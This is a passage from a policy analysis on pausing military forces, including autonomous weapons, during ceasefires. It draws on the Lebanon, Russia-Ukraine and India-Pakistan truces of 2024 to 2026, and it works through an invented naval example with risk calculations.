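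The statement doesn't cover autonomous conventional forces, but they could still cause a nuclear crisis. If a paused fleet automatically fired at a coastal launcher, and that launcher or a radar beside it belonged to the enemy's nuclear forces, people would still make every nuclear decision that followed, but under very bad conditions.

### Automatic retaliation by a paused force

A government that pauses its fleet might be tempted to copy the fail-deadly threat by announcing that its weapons will stay inactive during the pause, but that any attack will trigger an automatic response. Whether this makes sense depends on what the response is.

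| Automatic response | What the software has to establish | If it gets this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept the incoming weapon | Something is about to hit the ship | It may shoot down an aircraft |
| Fire at the launcher | Where the weapon came from, whose launcher it is, and whether it is still there | It attacks the opponent's forces, or a bystander |
| Retaliate more widely | The opponent's government ordered an attack | It restarts the war |

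Interception is already automatic in many close-in guns, and it ends when the threat does.

Critics may underrate the case for firing at the launcher. A hit on the launcher stops every missile it has not yet fired, while an interceptor stops only one. If a launcher fires one missile a minute and an officer takes five minutes to approve a shot, the launcher will have fired five more missiles by then. The technology is familiar, since armies have radars that trace a shell back to the gun. But a radar track can show where a missile came from without showing why someone fired it. The launch may be an accident, or a militia on the same coast may have fired the missile to make the fleet attack its neighbor. The software should therefore work out the launcher's position and prepare the shot, but a person should decide whether to fire.

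The case for automatic wider retaliation is much weaker. Perimeter exists because a nuclear strike might leave nobody able to respond. If a missile sinks a ship during a pause, the admiral may die, but the government is still there and can retaliate the next day, though by waiting it loses some surprise and perhaps some ships.

Stray shots are also far more common than stray nuclear explosions. No nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, whereas ceasefires often begin with someone firing late. Suppose that a pause lasts 30 days and that the chance of a stray shot is 2 percent a day. The chance of at least one is

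1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

Now suppose that the opponent has a 20 percent chance of deliberately attacking during the pause, and that a threat of automatic retaliation cuts this to 10 percent. If people handle retaliation, and manage to settle every stray shot, the war restarts with a probability of 20 percent. If the fleet retaliates automatically, the probability is

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.45) ≈ 51 percent.

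The threat has halved the danger it was meant to reduce but more than doubled the total danger. It would lower the total only if the chance of a stray shot were under about 11 percent for the month, or roughly one in 250 each day. The assumption that people settle every stray shot is generous, but they would have to fail most of the time before automation looked better.

Loss of contact is an even worse trigger than a shot, since ships lose communications through jamming, weather and broken equipment. A fleet that attacked whenever it lost contact with headquarters would behave like a drone that attacks after losing its link, but with many more weapons. SAC's rule is a better model for strike missiles, which should stay locked during a pause until a positive order arrives. The close-in guns can keep working, because they respond to what is approaching the ship and need no outside orders.

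An opponent might try to exploit that default by cutting the fleet's communications and then attacking. To discourage this without automating retaliation, the fleet can give a second commander elsewhere the authority to unlock the missiles and keep some launchers where the opponent can't find them. It should announce this arrangement before the pause begins, because the Soviet Union got little deterrence from a system it kept secret.

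## Partial truces in Lebanon, Ukraine and South Asia

If a fleet's operators promise that it will fire only in self-defense during a pause, they have to define self-defense, or their opponent will define it differently. Israel and Lebanon did not define the term in November 2024, when Israel agreed to stop "offensive" operations. Russia and Ukraine agreed in March 2025 to stop attacking each other's energy systems while their armies kept fighting. India and Pakistan agreed on May 10, 2025, to stop all firing, but both kept their air defenses on, and India's were firing again that night.

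### What Israel agreed to stop

Hezbollah began firing rockets at Israel in October 2023, in support of Hamas. In the fall of 2024 Israel bombed Lebanon heavily, killed Hezbollah's leader and sent troops across the border. The United States and France then arranged a truce, which started at 4 a.m. on November 27. Their ambassadors sent the text to the UN Security Council (de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield, *Letter dated 29 November 2024*).

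Hezbollah, which had fought Israel, was not a party to the Lebanon truce. Lebanon's government promised to prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from "carrying out any operations against Israel", and Israel promised not to carry out "any offensive military operations against Lebanese targets". The word "offensive" limits only Israel's promise. The agreement also preserved both countries' right of self-defense under international law. Israel was to withdraw within 60 days as the Lebanese army moved in, and a US-chaired committee would hear complaints.

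In a confidential letter to Israel, which soon leaked, the United States went further. It recognized Israel's right to act against threats developing outside southern Lebanon, including arms smuggling, if Lebanon could not or would not stop them. The letter also provided for Israeli surveillance flights over Lebanon, as long as the aircraft were hard to see and didn't break the sound barrier. UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, counts Israeli flights there as violations of a 2006 Security Council resolution, so a drone flight that the letter allows could still violate the resolution.

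### How "defensive" stretched

Within a week, both sides were describing their attacks as responses. On December 2 Hezbollah fired two projectiles at a disputed area under Israeli control and called this a "defensive and warning response" to Israeli violations. Israel hit more than 20 targets in reply. The Lieber Institute's *The Suspension of Hostilities in the Israel-Hezbollah Armed Conflict* (2024), a legal analysis written days later, proposed a practical test: an operation is defensive if it counters an attack that is under way or imminent, and offensive if it mainly aims to weaken the enemy.

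But that test covers only the word "offensive". In the Lieber Institute's view, the separate paragraph on self-defense allowed more, because Hezbollah's attacks formed one continuing campaign. If Hezbollah used the truce to restock its rockets, Israel could bomb them without breaching its promise, but it had no right to use force simply to enforce Lebanon's side of the deal. Netanyahu had already said, "We are enforcing this cease-fire with an iron fist." The legal distinction was hard for monitors to apply, because bombing a rocket store looks the same whether Israel calls it self-defense or enforcement.

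Later agreements widened the exception. A truce in April 2026 preserved Israel's right to act "at any time, against planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks", in a clause that mentioned only Israel's right (State Department text in *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations*, Jewish Virtual Library, 2026). A broader agreement in June again gave the right to both countries and barred anyone else from using it on their behalf (*Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement*, Naharnet). Just Security interprets this ban as aimed at Hezbollah and Iran. In the June agreement, Israel attributed its military actions to the attacks, threat and "hostile intent" of armed groups.

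| What Israel might strike | What it would need to know | Where the justification comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket in flight | Its path | Any reading of "defensive" |
| A crew about to launch | What the crew will do in the next few minutes | The ordinary meaning of an imminent attack |
| A growing stock of rockets | That Hezbollah is rearming for more attacks | The Lieber Institute's reading of the 2024 text |
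| People planning an attack | Their plans | The April 2026 text |
| A group with hostile intent | The group's aims | Israel's own explanation in June 2026 |

A radar can establish the first of these facts, but the last three depend on secret intelligence that the other side will dispute. A ship's software can test whether an object is approaching fast enough to be a missile, but it has no comparable test for a planned attack. If a paused force's orders used the April wording, the force would have to rely on what its intelligence officers believed that day.

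Israel had serious reasons to want the wider meaning. The 2006 resolution had also required Hezbollah to leave the border area, but nobody enforced this, and Hezbollah built an arsenal of an estimated 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles. Waiting for each rocket to be launched would have allowed the same buildup again. Lebanon answered that its own army should deal with the weapons and that Israel's strikes made this harder. Both arguments can be right, which is part of the problem with letting one party decide when the other's efforts have failed.

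### The truce's first year, and the war after it

UNIFIL's *One-year since the Cessation of Hostilities agreement* reports almost 7,800 violations of Lebanese airspace, more than 2,500 Israeli activities on the Lebanese side of the line and over 100 air attacks by the first anniversary of the ceasefire. UNIFIL had also found more than 360 illegal stores of weapons and ammunition. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Israel's attacks continue one year into ceasefire* cites four UN-documented incidents of fire from Lebanon toward Israel, none of which hurt anyone.

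The total of 10,000 violations is misleading by itself because about three-quarters were flights. The number of air attacks, however, understates the violence. Arab News reported that ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, had counted 1,846 Israeli attacks as of December 2025, with only about two days a month free of them. UNIFIL patrols only the south, and ACLED probably also counted shelling and other attacks, which would explain much of the gap. A pause agreement needs to define violations before monitors start counting them.

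Lebanese authorities reported 331 deaths in the truce's first year, and the UN human rights office had verified that at least 127 of the dead were civilians (Farge, *Israeli strikes have killed at least 127 civilians in Lebanon since ceasefire*, 2025). About 4,000 Lebanese had died in the nearly 14 months before the truce, so the monthly average fell by about 90 percent, from roughly 290 to 28. *The Israeli–Lebanese Ceasefire* (Nohra and Daaboul, 2025) credits the agreement with preventing an immediate return to full-scale war but finds that it brought no durable calm.

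Surveillance changed less than killing did. UNIFIL's monthly count of airspace violations fell from almost 900 in November 2024 to almost 600 in December, but rose above 1,000 in October 2025. A UNIFIL officer thought Israel was using the flights to watch and to exert pressure. Israel kept troops at five positions in Lebanon after the withdrawal deadline, and its government said the Lebanese state had not fully carried out its side of the deal.

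The truce collapsed on March 2, 2026, two days after Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Hezbollah fired into northern Israel and later called this a "defensive act" after more than a year of Israeli attacks. Within two days, UNIFIL (2026) recorded several airstrikes and hundreds of incidents of fire across the line. Israeli troops invaded again. By mid-August, Israeli strikes had killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon, and about 40 soldiers and three civilians had died on the Israeli side, according to ABC News' *Israeli airstrikes on southern Lebanon kill 11 people* (2026).

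RTÉ's *What's in the Lebanon ceasefire deal and will it hold?* reports that the April truce left Israeli forces deep inside southern Lebanon. The fighting continued, and another truce began in June. On August 15 Israeli strikes killed 11 people, including three children. Israel said it had struck the headquarters that ordered a Hezbollah attack on Israeli soldiers inside Lebanon, three of whom were seriously wounded. Lebanon's prime minister replied that the women and children killed were not military targets. Later that month Hezbollah reportedly attacked with drones and Israel retaliated (UN News, *Lebanon*, 2026).

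In October 2026 UNIFIL counted 90 Israeli airstrikes and 2,840 artillery shells in southern Lebanon (Ibrahim, *UNIFIL records 2,840 Israeli artillery shells, 90 airstrikes in southern Lebanon*, 2026). Israel carried out nearly as many airstrikes in that one month of the June truce as UNIFIL recorded in the first year of the 2024 truce. But there were 870 airspace violations, fewer than in October 2025, so anyone who judged the truce by those alone would have thought it was improving.

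Strikes were still hitting southern Lebanon at the end of November, according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026). About 300,000 people could not go home. Naharnet's *UN peacekeepers are surrounded by devastation in Israeli-occupied southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that UNIFIL's mandate expires at the end of December, with no agreement on what will replace it. Without UNIFIL, the two sides will have even less shared evidence about which attacks were defensive.

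### Russia and Ukraine: sparing the power stations

On March 11, 2025, Ukraine accepted an American proposal to stop all fighting for 30 days. In a call with Trump a week later, Putin agreed only to a 30-day halt in strikes on energy targets.

The governments disagreed at once about the truce's scope. The White House said it covered "energy and infrastructure", which could have included railways and ports, while the Kremlin said it covered energy infrastructure. The Kremlin later published a list of protected sites that included refineries, pipelines, oil storage, power stations, substations and dams. It dated the truce from March 18, but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, dated it from March 25, when the United States published the results of further talks. A refinery strike on March 20 therefore violated the truce only under the Kremlin's start date. Nobody was assigned to monitor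 compliance, and the Kremlin said that either side could consider itself released from the truce if the other violated it.

Russia said that seven of its drones were already heading for Ukrainian energy sites when Putin ordered the pause, and that its own air defenses shot them down. If so, Russia used its defenses to enforce its own pause, much as a ship could shoot down its own runaway missile. But Ukraine said that Russia launched about 150 drones that night and hit energy facilities. One attack damaged a railway's power supply, which is part of the electricity system but which an army trying to stop trains would consider a transport target.

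Over the next month the two governments accused each other of violations almost daily, but large Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid became rare, and Ukraine mostly avoided striking Russian refineries. By Ukrainian counts, Russia launched about 4,200 long-range drones in March, 2,500 in April and close to 4,000 in May.

Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose despite fewer drones. UN monitors counted 164 civilians killed and 910 injured in March, then 209 killed and 1,146 injured in April. Two Russian missile attacks in April, on Kryvyi Rih and Sumy, killed about 55 people in total. The moratorium covered neither attack because it protected transformers and fuel tanks, not apartment blocks and playgrounds. Those were still covered by the ordinary laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians but had not prevented these.

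On April 18 the Kremlin said that the month-long partial truce was over. The next day Putin declared a 30-hour Easter truce covering all fighting. Zelensky reported nearly 3,000 Russian violations but said there had been no air-raid alerts on Easter Sunday. Russia accused Ukraine of almost 5,000 violations. A government can stop long-range weapons quickly because they need orders from a fairly small number of headquarters. Stopping thousands of frightened soldiers who can see the enemy's trench is much harder. Autonomous strike weapons should be closer to long-range weapons in how quickly they can be stopped, provided that they can still receive orders.

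Zelensky offered to extend the halt in long-range strikes on civilian infrastructure for 30 days, but Russia did not accept. That May, Russia declared another short truce for the anniversary of victory over Nazi Germany. Ukraine rejected it as a gesture and repeated its demand for 30 days. Both countries later resumed heavy attacks on energy infrastructure. Ukraine stepped up its strikes on refineries that August, and Russia hit gas and power facilities hard in the fall.

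A dispute over dates returned during a severe cold spell in January 2026. Trump said Putin had agreed not to attack Kyiv and other cities for a week. The Kremlin said the request ran until February 1, only a few days away. Zelensky said that attacks on energy had paused but that Russia was shifting its fire to transport. Early on February 3, Russia attacked the power system with more than 70 missiles and about 450 drones. Ukrainians counted less than a week of restraint, while Trump said Putin had kept his word.

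Much narrower truces have worked better. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy, lost its last external power line in September 2025 and had to cool its reactors with diesel generators. The International Atomic Energy Agency persuaded both armies to stop firing in small areas around the damaged lines, and crews restored the power in October. Both sides wanted to avoid a nuclear accident, the areas were marked on a map, and the agency's staff were at the plant. Each truce also had an obvious end, when the crews finished the repair or left. These conditions are hard to reproduce across a front line of more than 1,000 kilometers.

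### India and Pakistan: air-defense fire after the deadline

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and attacked sites there on May 7. Over the next three days the two nuclear-armed countries exchanged missiles, artillery fire and, for the first time on a large scale, drones.

On the afternoon of May 10, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart. The two officers agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Indian time, and to talk again on May 12. Unlike the other two arrangements, this one exempted no category of attack. Its public terms included no instructions about defenses or unarmed surveillance drones.

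That evening people in Srinagar, the largest city in Indian-controlled Kashmir, heard explosions. The region's chief minister, Omar Abdullah, first asked on social media what had happened to the ceasefire, then wrote that air-defense units in the middle of the city had opened fire. Indian officials also reported drones over Gujarat, hundreds of miles to the south. India's foreign secretary accused Pakistan of repeatedly violating the ceasefire and said that Indian forces were responding. Pakistan said it remained committed to the ceasefire, accused India of violating it, and asked to address the problem through military channels.

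India's director of military operations said that Pakistani troops had fired across the line in Kashmir and then sent drones. That account may be right, but the explosions over Srinagar could not confirm it, because an air-defense gun sounds the same whether it is firing at an attack drone, an unarmed one or nothing at all. Residents who see tracer rounds conclude that the city is under attack, and troops nearby may conclude the same and start firing too.

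On May 9, India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border the night before, possibly to test Indian air defenses and collect intelligence. Pakistan had reported shooting down dozens of Indian drones, including Harops. After this, each army had reason to see a lone surveillance drone as preparation for a strike, but each also wanted to fly its own drones to check that the other was complying. If a Harop can stay up for nine hours, one launched just before 5 p.m. could still have been circling after midnight. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a gunner who saw one could not have known when it took off.

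False sightings can produce apparent violations even if nobody is flying anything. Suppose that an army has 200 gun positions near the border, and that on a tense night each has a 1 percent chance of firing at a bird, a star or its own side's drone. The chance that at least one position fires is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

So every headquarters in an army could obey the ceasefire while its gunners kept firing at drones. A drone ban would help, since gunners could then treat any drone as a breach, but both armies would lose their aerial surveillance when they most wanted to watch each other. The alternative is to register flights, allowing a few unarmed drones on announced routes and leaving all others open to challenge, though someone would still have to give the routes to every gun crew.

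By the morning of May 11 the border was mostly quiet. The Indian officer said he had sent his counterpart a hotline message listing the violations and warning of a fierce response to any more. When the two men spoke on May 12, they agreed that neither side should fire a single shot and that both would consider reducing their forward forces. Indian guns fired at suspected drones near the border again that night, but the ceasefire survived. By the end of May, Pakistan's most senior general said that both armies were close to their pre-crisis positions. Troop withdrawals, like the departure of refueling aircraft, are far better evidence of restraint than a statement.

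The hotline gave both governments a way to raise accusations without firing missiles, though it did not establish who had flown the drones or prove that every reported drone existed. How much it contributed is hard to know, because the firing had largely stopped before the officers spoke again. In January 2026 India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said that small Pakistani drones had been appearing near the line with their lights on. He thought they were probably defensive, sent up to check whether India was preparing to attack, but said the directors of military operations had discussed them and India had asked Pakistan to rein them in. Eight months after the fighting, the two armies still had no public rule for such flights.

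### Did the terms make the difference?

A pause should stop the damage, give people time to decide and signal restraint.

| | Stopped the damage | Gave people time | Signaled restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, first year | Largely, judging by deaths | 15 months, with little progress on disarmament or full withdrawal | Weakly, given near-daily Israeli strikes |
| Energy moratorium | For energy sites, but civilian deaths rose | One month, which produced no wider truce | Weakly, since other attacks continued |
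| India and Pakistan | Almost completely after the first night | Two days until the next talks, then weeks to move troops | Fairly strongly, once troops moved back |

The energy moratorium is the clearest test of whether the terms themselves had an effect, because the same leaders, armies and American pressure affected strikes on power stations and strikes on everything else. If exhaustion or goodwill had caused the restraint, both kinds of attack should have become less deadly. Only the protected targets clearly benefited, which suggests that the terms changed what Russia aimed at more than how much violence it was willing to use. The comparison is still imperfect, because spring was arriving and a strike on the power grid does less harm when people don't need heating.

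In Lebanon, the effect of the truce's terms is harder to separate from the effect of Hezbollah's defeat. Hezbollah had lost its leader and many of its weapons, and it hardly responded to more than a year of Israeli attacks. A stronger Hezbollah might have ended the same truce in its first week. The timing of its return to war also suggests that the attack on Iran mattered more than any of the truce's terms, although Hezbollah denied the connection.

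India and Pakistan had reasons to stop fighting whatever the terms. Each could claim victory at home, and each feared further escalation. American officials pressed both governments, and Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, though India insists that it agreed the ceasefire directly with Pakistan. Almost any terms can work when both governments want to stop, but the near-complete terms may have helped by making violations easier to recognize.

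These cases cannot provide a general success rate. If India and Pakistan count as the one success in three, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 91 percent. Even that range depends on treating the three as a random sample of similar truces, but they are well-known episodes between very different opponents. The India-Pakistan truce was also the least partial of the three. Nobody can observe the alternatives, such as how many Lebanese would have died in the following year if Israel had refused any deal that restricted it further.

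### Whether a partial pause is worth having

Supporters of partial pauses can argue that insisting on a complete ceasefire would have produced no truce at all. Ukraine had accepted a complete ceasefire but Russia refused, so the only pause available in March 2025 was one that protected power stations. Israel would probably not have signed a text that barred it from acting while Hezbollah rearmed. Even a truce that fails after 15 months can still save thousands of lives, and Lebanon's drop in deaths is large enough to take seriously.

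But a partial pause can also make the remaining violence easier to justify. Russia could present itself as cooperating with peace efforts while it bombed cities, and the energy deal took some of the pressure off Putin to accept a full ceasefire. When Israel struck Lebanese villages, it could cite an agreement that Lebanon had accepted. The parties can also dispute the limits of each exemption, such as whether a target was energy or transport infrastructure, whether a pause began on March 18 or March 25, or whether a strike was self-defense or enforcement. Full ceasefires lead to disputes too, as the night of May 10 showed, but not over whether the terms permitted a missile strike.

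That objection is strongest against exemptions that depend on motive. The exemption for "defensive" action failed in Lebanon because the attacker judged the victim's intentions. The Kremlin's list of energy sites was narrower and led to fewer disputes about meaning, though many about facts. Allowing a paused warship to shoot at a missile heading toward it within 20 kilometers is more like the list, because the other ship's crew can check the distance even if they reject the explanation.

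## A defense-only pause for a mixed autonomous force, worked through

To apply a rule that lets a warship shoot only at missiles within 20 kilometers, a navy has to turn it into orders for every gun, launcher and drone it has at sea. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A naval group has ten crewed warships, each with a close-in gun, long-range interceptors and strike missiles. Thirty small uncrewed boats, with one gun each, sail around them. The warships have also launched 20 armed drones and six surveillance drones, which fly themselves while operators on the ships supervise. After an exchange of fire that neither side seems to have planned, the group's government and its opponent agree to pause for 72 hours. The opponent's fleet is 100 kilometers away. Under the pause order, the group must stop attacking but keep defending itself.

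### Weapon control orders

American air defenders already have an order that sounds like a pause, "weapons hold", under which a unit may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above. It is one of three settings in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, a 2017 manual that a newer edition has since replaced. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, a unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly. A commander can use different settings for different weapons and areas at the same time. The US Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023) applies the same three settings to defense against drones.

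Weapons hold would stop most of the group's fire, but it has a broad exception for self-defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of engagement give unit commanders a permanent right and obligation to defend against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Israel used similar words in June 2026 to explain its strikes in Lebanon. A captain on weapons hold could therefore argue for shooting at an aircraft 100 kilometers away that seemed to be preparing an attack.

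Ordering "point defense only" wouldn't solve this. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) defines point defense by the limited area it protects and sets no maximum range. One of its examples is a missile unit protecting a carrier strike group, and such a unit could be long-range.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American forces generally announce these settings by voice and text chat, not over the data links that connect weapon systems. This is a problem for autonomous units, which need a digital order that their software can authenticate and carry out.

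### Proposals for pausing military AI

The circuit-breaker proposal from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law doesn't specify what each kind of weapon should do during a pause, but it suggests that the Pentagon's AI office simulate escalation and test such safeguards before any treaty exists. A navy could test a pause plan the same way.

CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the Geneva negotiators' draft from December 2025, is more specific about individual weapons. It would limit how many times a weapon can engage targets by itself and stop it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person involved. It would also require that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or deactivate itself. So a drone that nobody can switch off might still comply if it deactivates itself later, perhaps after the pause has failed.

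In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to keep the provisions on deactivation and on human control of a weapon's targets. The talks will now run until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a February 2026 summit on military AI held outside the UN, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The group in this example therefore can't assume that its opponent's weapons were built to be paused.

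### What each part of the group does

| Component | What stops | What continues | Permitted targets and area | On losing contact | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike missiles on crewed ships | All launches | Nothing | None | Stay locked | The government, then the captain |
| Close-in guns on crewed ships | Automatic fire at slower objects | Automatic fire at objects faster than 250 m/s | Objects closing on the ship within 1.5 km; slower ones need an operator's approval | No change | The captain, on the group commander's order |
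| Long-range interceptors | Automatic fire, and all fire at aircraft, ships and land | Tracking and preparing shots | Missiles within 20 km and ballistic missiles heading for the group, with an officer's approval | No change; the officer is on board | The group commander |
| Guns on uncrewed boats | All fire | Radar, cameras and steering | None | Stay locked; the boat sails to a point behind the ships | The group commander |
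| Armed drones | Attacks and the search for targets | The flight home | None | Disarm and fly home by a set route | The government, then an operator for each drone |
| Surveillance drones | Flights within 50 km of the opponent, and targeting data for strike weapons | Watching the sea and air around the group | Unarmed | Fly home by an announced route | The group commander |

The lock on the strike missiles prevents a software fault or a hasty officer from restarting the war, and the government can still order a launch later, through a second commander ashore if necessary. Some officers would still rather leave the missiles unlocked, because an opponent who expects an instant reply may be less likely to attack.

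The ships' guns use the speed test suggested earlier for Phalanx. Requiring approval for every shot would protect a fast jet that strayed too close, but it would leave an operator only about five seconds to approve a shot at an ordinary anti-ship missile.

Both sides will dislike the interceptor rule, which a simple monitor enforces. The opponent would prefer the interceptors off, while the group's captains would want to shoot down a bomber before it fires. The rule also conflicts with the broad American view of self-defense, so the government has to state in the order that it accepts the extra risk. Otherwise a captain could reasonably think the standing rules require a shot at longer range.

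Locking the boats' guns means the opponent could sink a boat without being shot at. Turkey's delegate told the UN talks that rules on human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon and, according to the UN transcript, mentioned self-protection among the functions a person can authorize in advance. That is a fair argument for letting the boats defend themselves, but a mistaken burst from a boat's gun might kill someone, and losing a boat kills nobody. The US Air Force notes that self-defense may or may not extend to defending others, so the order must also say that in this plan it doesn't, and that a warship may not fire to protect a boat.

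The armed drones could attack within minutes if they circled near the ships instead of landing, but they would burn fuel, risk losing contact and look to the opponent like the start of another raid. Once they land, crews remove the warheads so that relaunching the drones takes longer.

Surveillance drones could be more useful close to the opponent, where they could check whether it was keeping the pause, but its gunners might mistake them for armed drones. The 50-kilometer limit is meant to prevent this, although the drones will see less detail.

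### The first hours

1. The commander sends the pause order by voice and in digital form. Officers lock the strike missiles, and the boats' software locks their guns.
2. Crews deal with weapons in flight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish "cease engagement", which lets missiles in flight continue to their targets, from "hold fire", an emergency order to stop them if that is technically possible. The group uses hold fire for its strike weapons and for any interceptor chasing an aircraft. An interceptor chasing a missile continues, because aborting it would let the missile through. If nobody can recall a strike weapon, the commander immediately tells the opponent where it is going and when it could arrive.
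3. Operators bring the armed drones home, starting with those nearest the opponent. A drone 90 kilometers away that flies at 40 meters a second takes about 38 minutes.
4. Gun crews switch to the narrower rules before the drones arrive. The US Army warns that many friendly drones carry no device to identify themselves and look like enemy ones. At 40 meters a second, the returning drones are far too slow to trigger automatic fire.
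5. Every ship, boat and drone reports its actual state, not just that it received the order. When American units temporarily transfer authority over air defenses, the unit giving it up, the unit receiving it and their subordinates all have to acknowledge the change. The group follows the same practice, and the commander treats any unit that doesn't answer as still active.
6. The commander tells the opponent what has stopped, how many drones are missing and how long they can stay in the air.

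The opponent can watch the drones fly home but can't check their software. Weapons inspectors faced a similar problem under the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the identical-looking SS-25. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no comparable test. Methods for working out what a neural network is doing don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

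A reliable way to talk is therefore especially valuable. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Jiang, of Fudan University, for a US-China hotline for AI incidents. Jiang warned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Jiang was talking mainly about cyberattacks, but a burst of gunfire can cause the same confusion.

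The opponent's pilots need to know how far to stay from the ships, but the commander shouldn't tell them that the guns fire automatically at targets faster than 250 meters a second. An attacker could use that figure to choose a slower missile.

### The risk of firing by accident

Suppose first that all 40 guns, on ships and boats, stay in automatic mode. Over 72 hours they run for 40 × 72 = 2,880 gun-hours. If a gun makes one false engagement per 100,000 hours on average, the chance of at least one during the pause is

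1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 3 percent.

At one false engagement per 10,000 hours, the chance is about 25 percent. Both rates are assumptions. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than one per 100,000 hours, the group would have to run all 40 guns continuously for more than ten months without a false engagement. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defense bill, as described by the Arms Control Association, could eventually provide better figures.

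The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but guns with the same software, in the same weather and facing the same jammer, will tend to fail together. If mistakes happen in five guns at a time, with the average rate still at one per 10,000 gun-hours, the chance of any incident falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, but five guns firing together look much more like an attack than one does.

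Jamming or bad weather can also raise the rate. If it increases tenfold for six of the 72 hours, the chance of at least one false engagement rises from 25 to 40 percent. Measuring the rate only on quiet days would therefore underestimate the risk.

Locking the 30 boats' guns leaves only ten guns in automatic mode. At the higher rate, that reduces the chance of a false engagement by any gun to about 7 percent.

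### When a defense should stay on

A defense is worth leaving on when

*aS* > *fC*,

where *a* is the chance of an attack during the pause, *S* is the loss the defense would prevent, *f* is the chance that it fires at the wrong thing, and *C* is the cost of that incident, including the risk that it restarts the war. This rule determines how a weapon should be set for the whole pause, while the firing threshold used earlier applies to one object on the radar.

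Suppose each vessel has a 2 percent chance of facing a missile. A crewed ship and its crew count as 1,000 points and a boat as 10. Under the pause rules, a ship's interceptors stop 70 percent of missiles, but would stop 90 percent if they could fire automatically at full range. The gun stops half of the missiles that reach it. At the higher rate, each weapon in automatic mode has a 0.72 percent chance of a false engagement over 72 hours. Requiring an officer's approval prevents nine in ten of those mistakes.

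| Defense | Expected benefit (*aS*) | Expected cost (*fC*) | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a crewed ship | 2% × 150 = 3 | 0.72% × 100 = 0.7 | On |
| Close-in gun on an uncrewed boat | 2% × 5 = 0.1 | 0.72% × 100 = 0.7 | Off |
| Interceptors within 20 km, with approval | 2% × 350 = 7 | 0.072% × 1,000 = 0.7 | On |
| Interceptors automatic at full range (added benefit) | 2% × 100 = 2 | 0.72% × 3,000 = 22 | Off |

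The two guns are equally likely to make a mistake, but the boat's gun protects something worth a hundredth as much. The interceptors' result depends on how the group uses them, because most of their benefit comes from shots close to the ship, while long shots add little protection and could hit a distant airliner.

The officer's approval helps only if the officer really checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people who supervise fast machines under time pressure end up rubber-stamping the machines' decisions. If the officer approved everything, the cost in the third row would rise to 7.2, slightly more than the benefit. Removing the officer isn't attractive either. The US Air Force's *Counterair* (2019) tells American air defenders to use "great caution" when machines identify friend and foe by themselves, to avoid friendly fire.

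Some of these results are sensitive to the assumed error rate. At one false engagement per 100,000 hours, the expected harm from the boat's gun would be 0.07, low enough to justify leaving it on, and the full-range interceptors would prevent nearly as much harm as they caused. Since nobody in the group has shown that the rate is that low, the cautious settings are better, at least for a first pause.

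The chance of attack matters just as much, because the full-range interceptors become worth using once it passes about 22 percent. The rule also treats that chance as fixed, but seeing long-range defenses ready to fire could lead an opponent to attack first or not to attack at all.

### A decoy, an unknown drone and a real attack

On the first night, a decoy that looks like a missile but has no warhead heads for one of the ships at 300 meters a second. Perhaps a militia that wants the pause to fail launched it. The officer may waste an interceptor on the decoy, and if it comes close enough, the gun destroys it. Neither shot harms anyone, and the ship's records show that the ship fired at a fast object coming straight at it.

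A stream of decoys would be more dangerous because it could empty the magazines. If the group applied the draft UN text's limit on the number of engagements by locking a gun after five, an attacker could send five decoys and then a real missile. The group's software should instead alert the captain after five engagements and let the gun keep firing.

The next morning, a warship's crew detects a small drone 5 kilometers away, approaching at 50 meters a second. It could be an opponent's surveillance or attack drone, or one of the group's own that has lost contact. The US Army advises units to treat an unidentified drone as a possible sign of an imminent attack. It also warns that letting junior units decide whether to fire speeds up the response but increases the risk of shooting down friendly drones.

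The crew has 100 seconds. It checks the list of missing drones, looks through the gun's camera and calls the opponent on the hotline. If the drone comes within 1.5 kilometers and is still approaching, the operator has to decide. Suppose that an attack drone would do 100 points of damage to the ship and that destroying a harmless drone would cost 30. The earlier threshold, *W*/(*L* + *W*), is then

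30 ÷ (100 + 30) ≈ 23 percent.

The operator can therefore fire with much less certainty than a shot at a crewed aircraft would require. If the same drone headed for an uncrewed boat and could do only 5 points of damage, the threshold would be 86 percent. Under the plan, the boat's gun stays locked, even though the boat may be lost.

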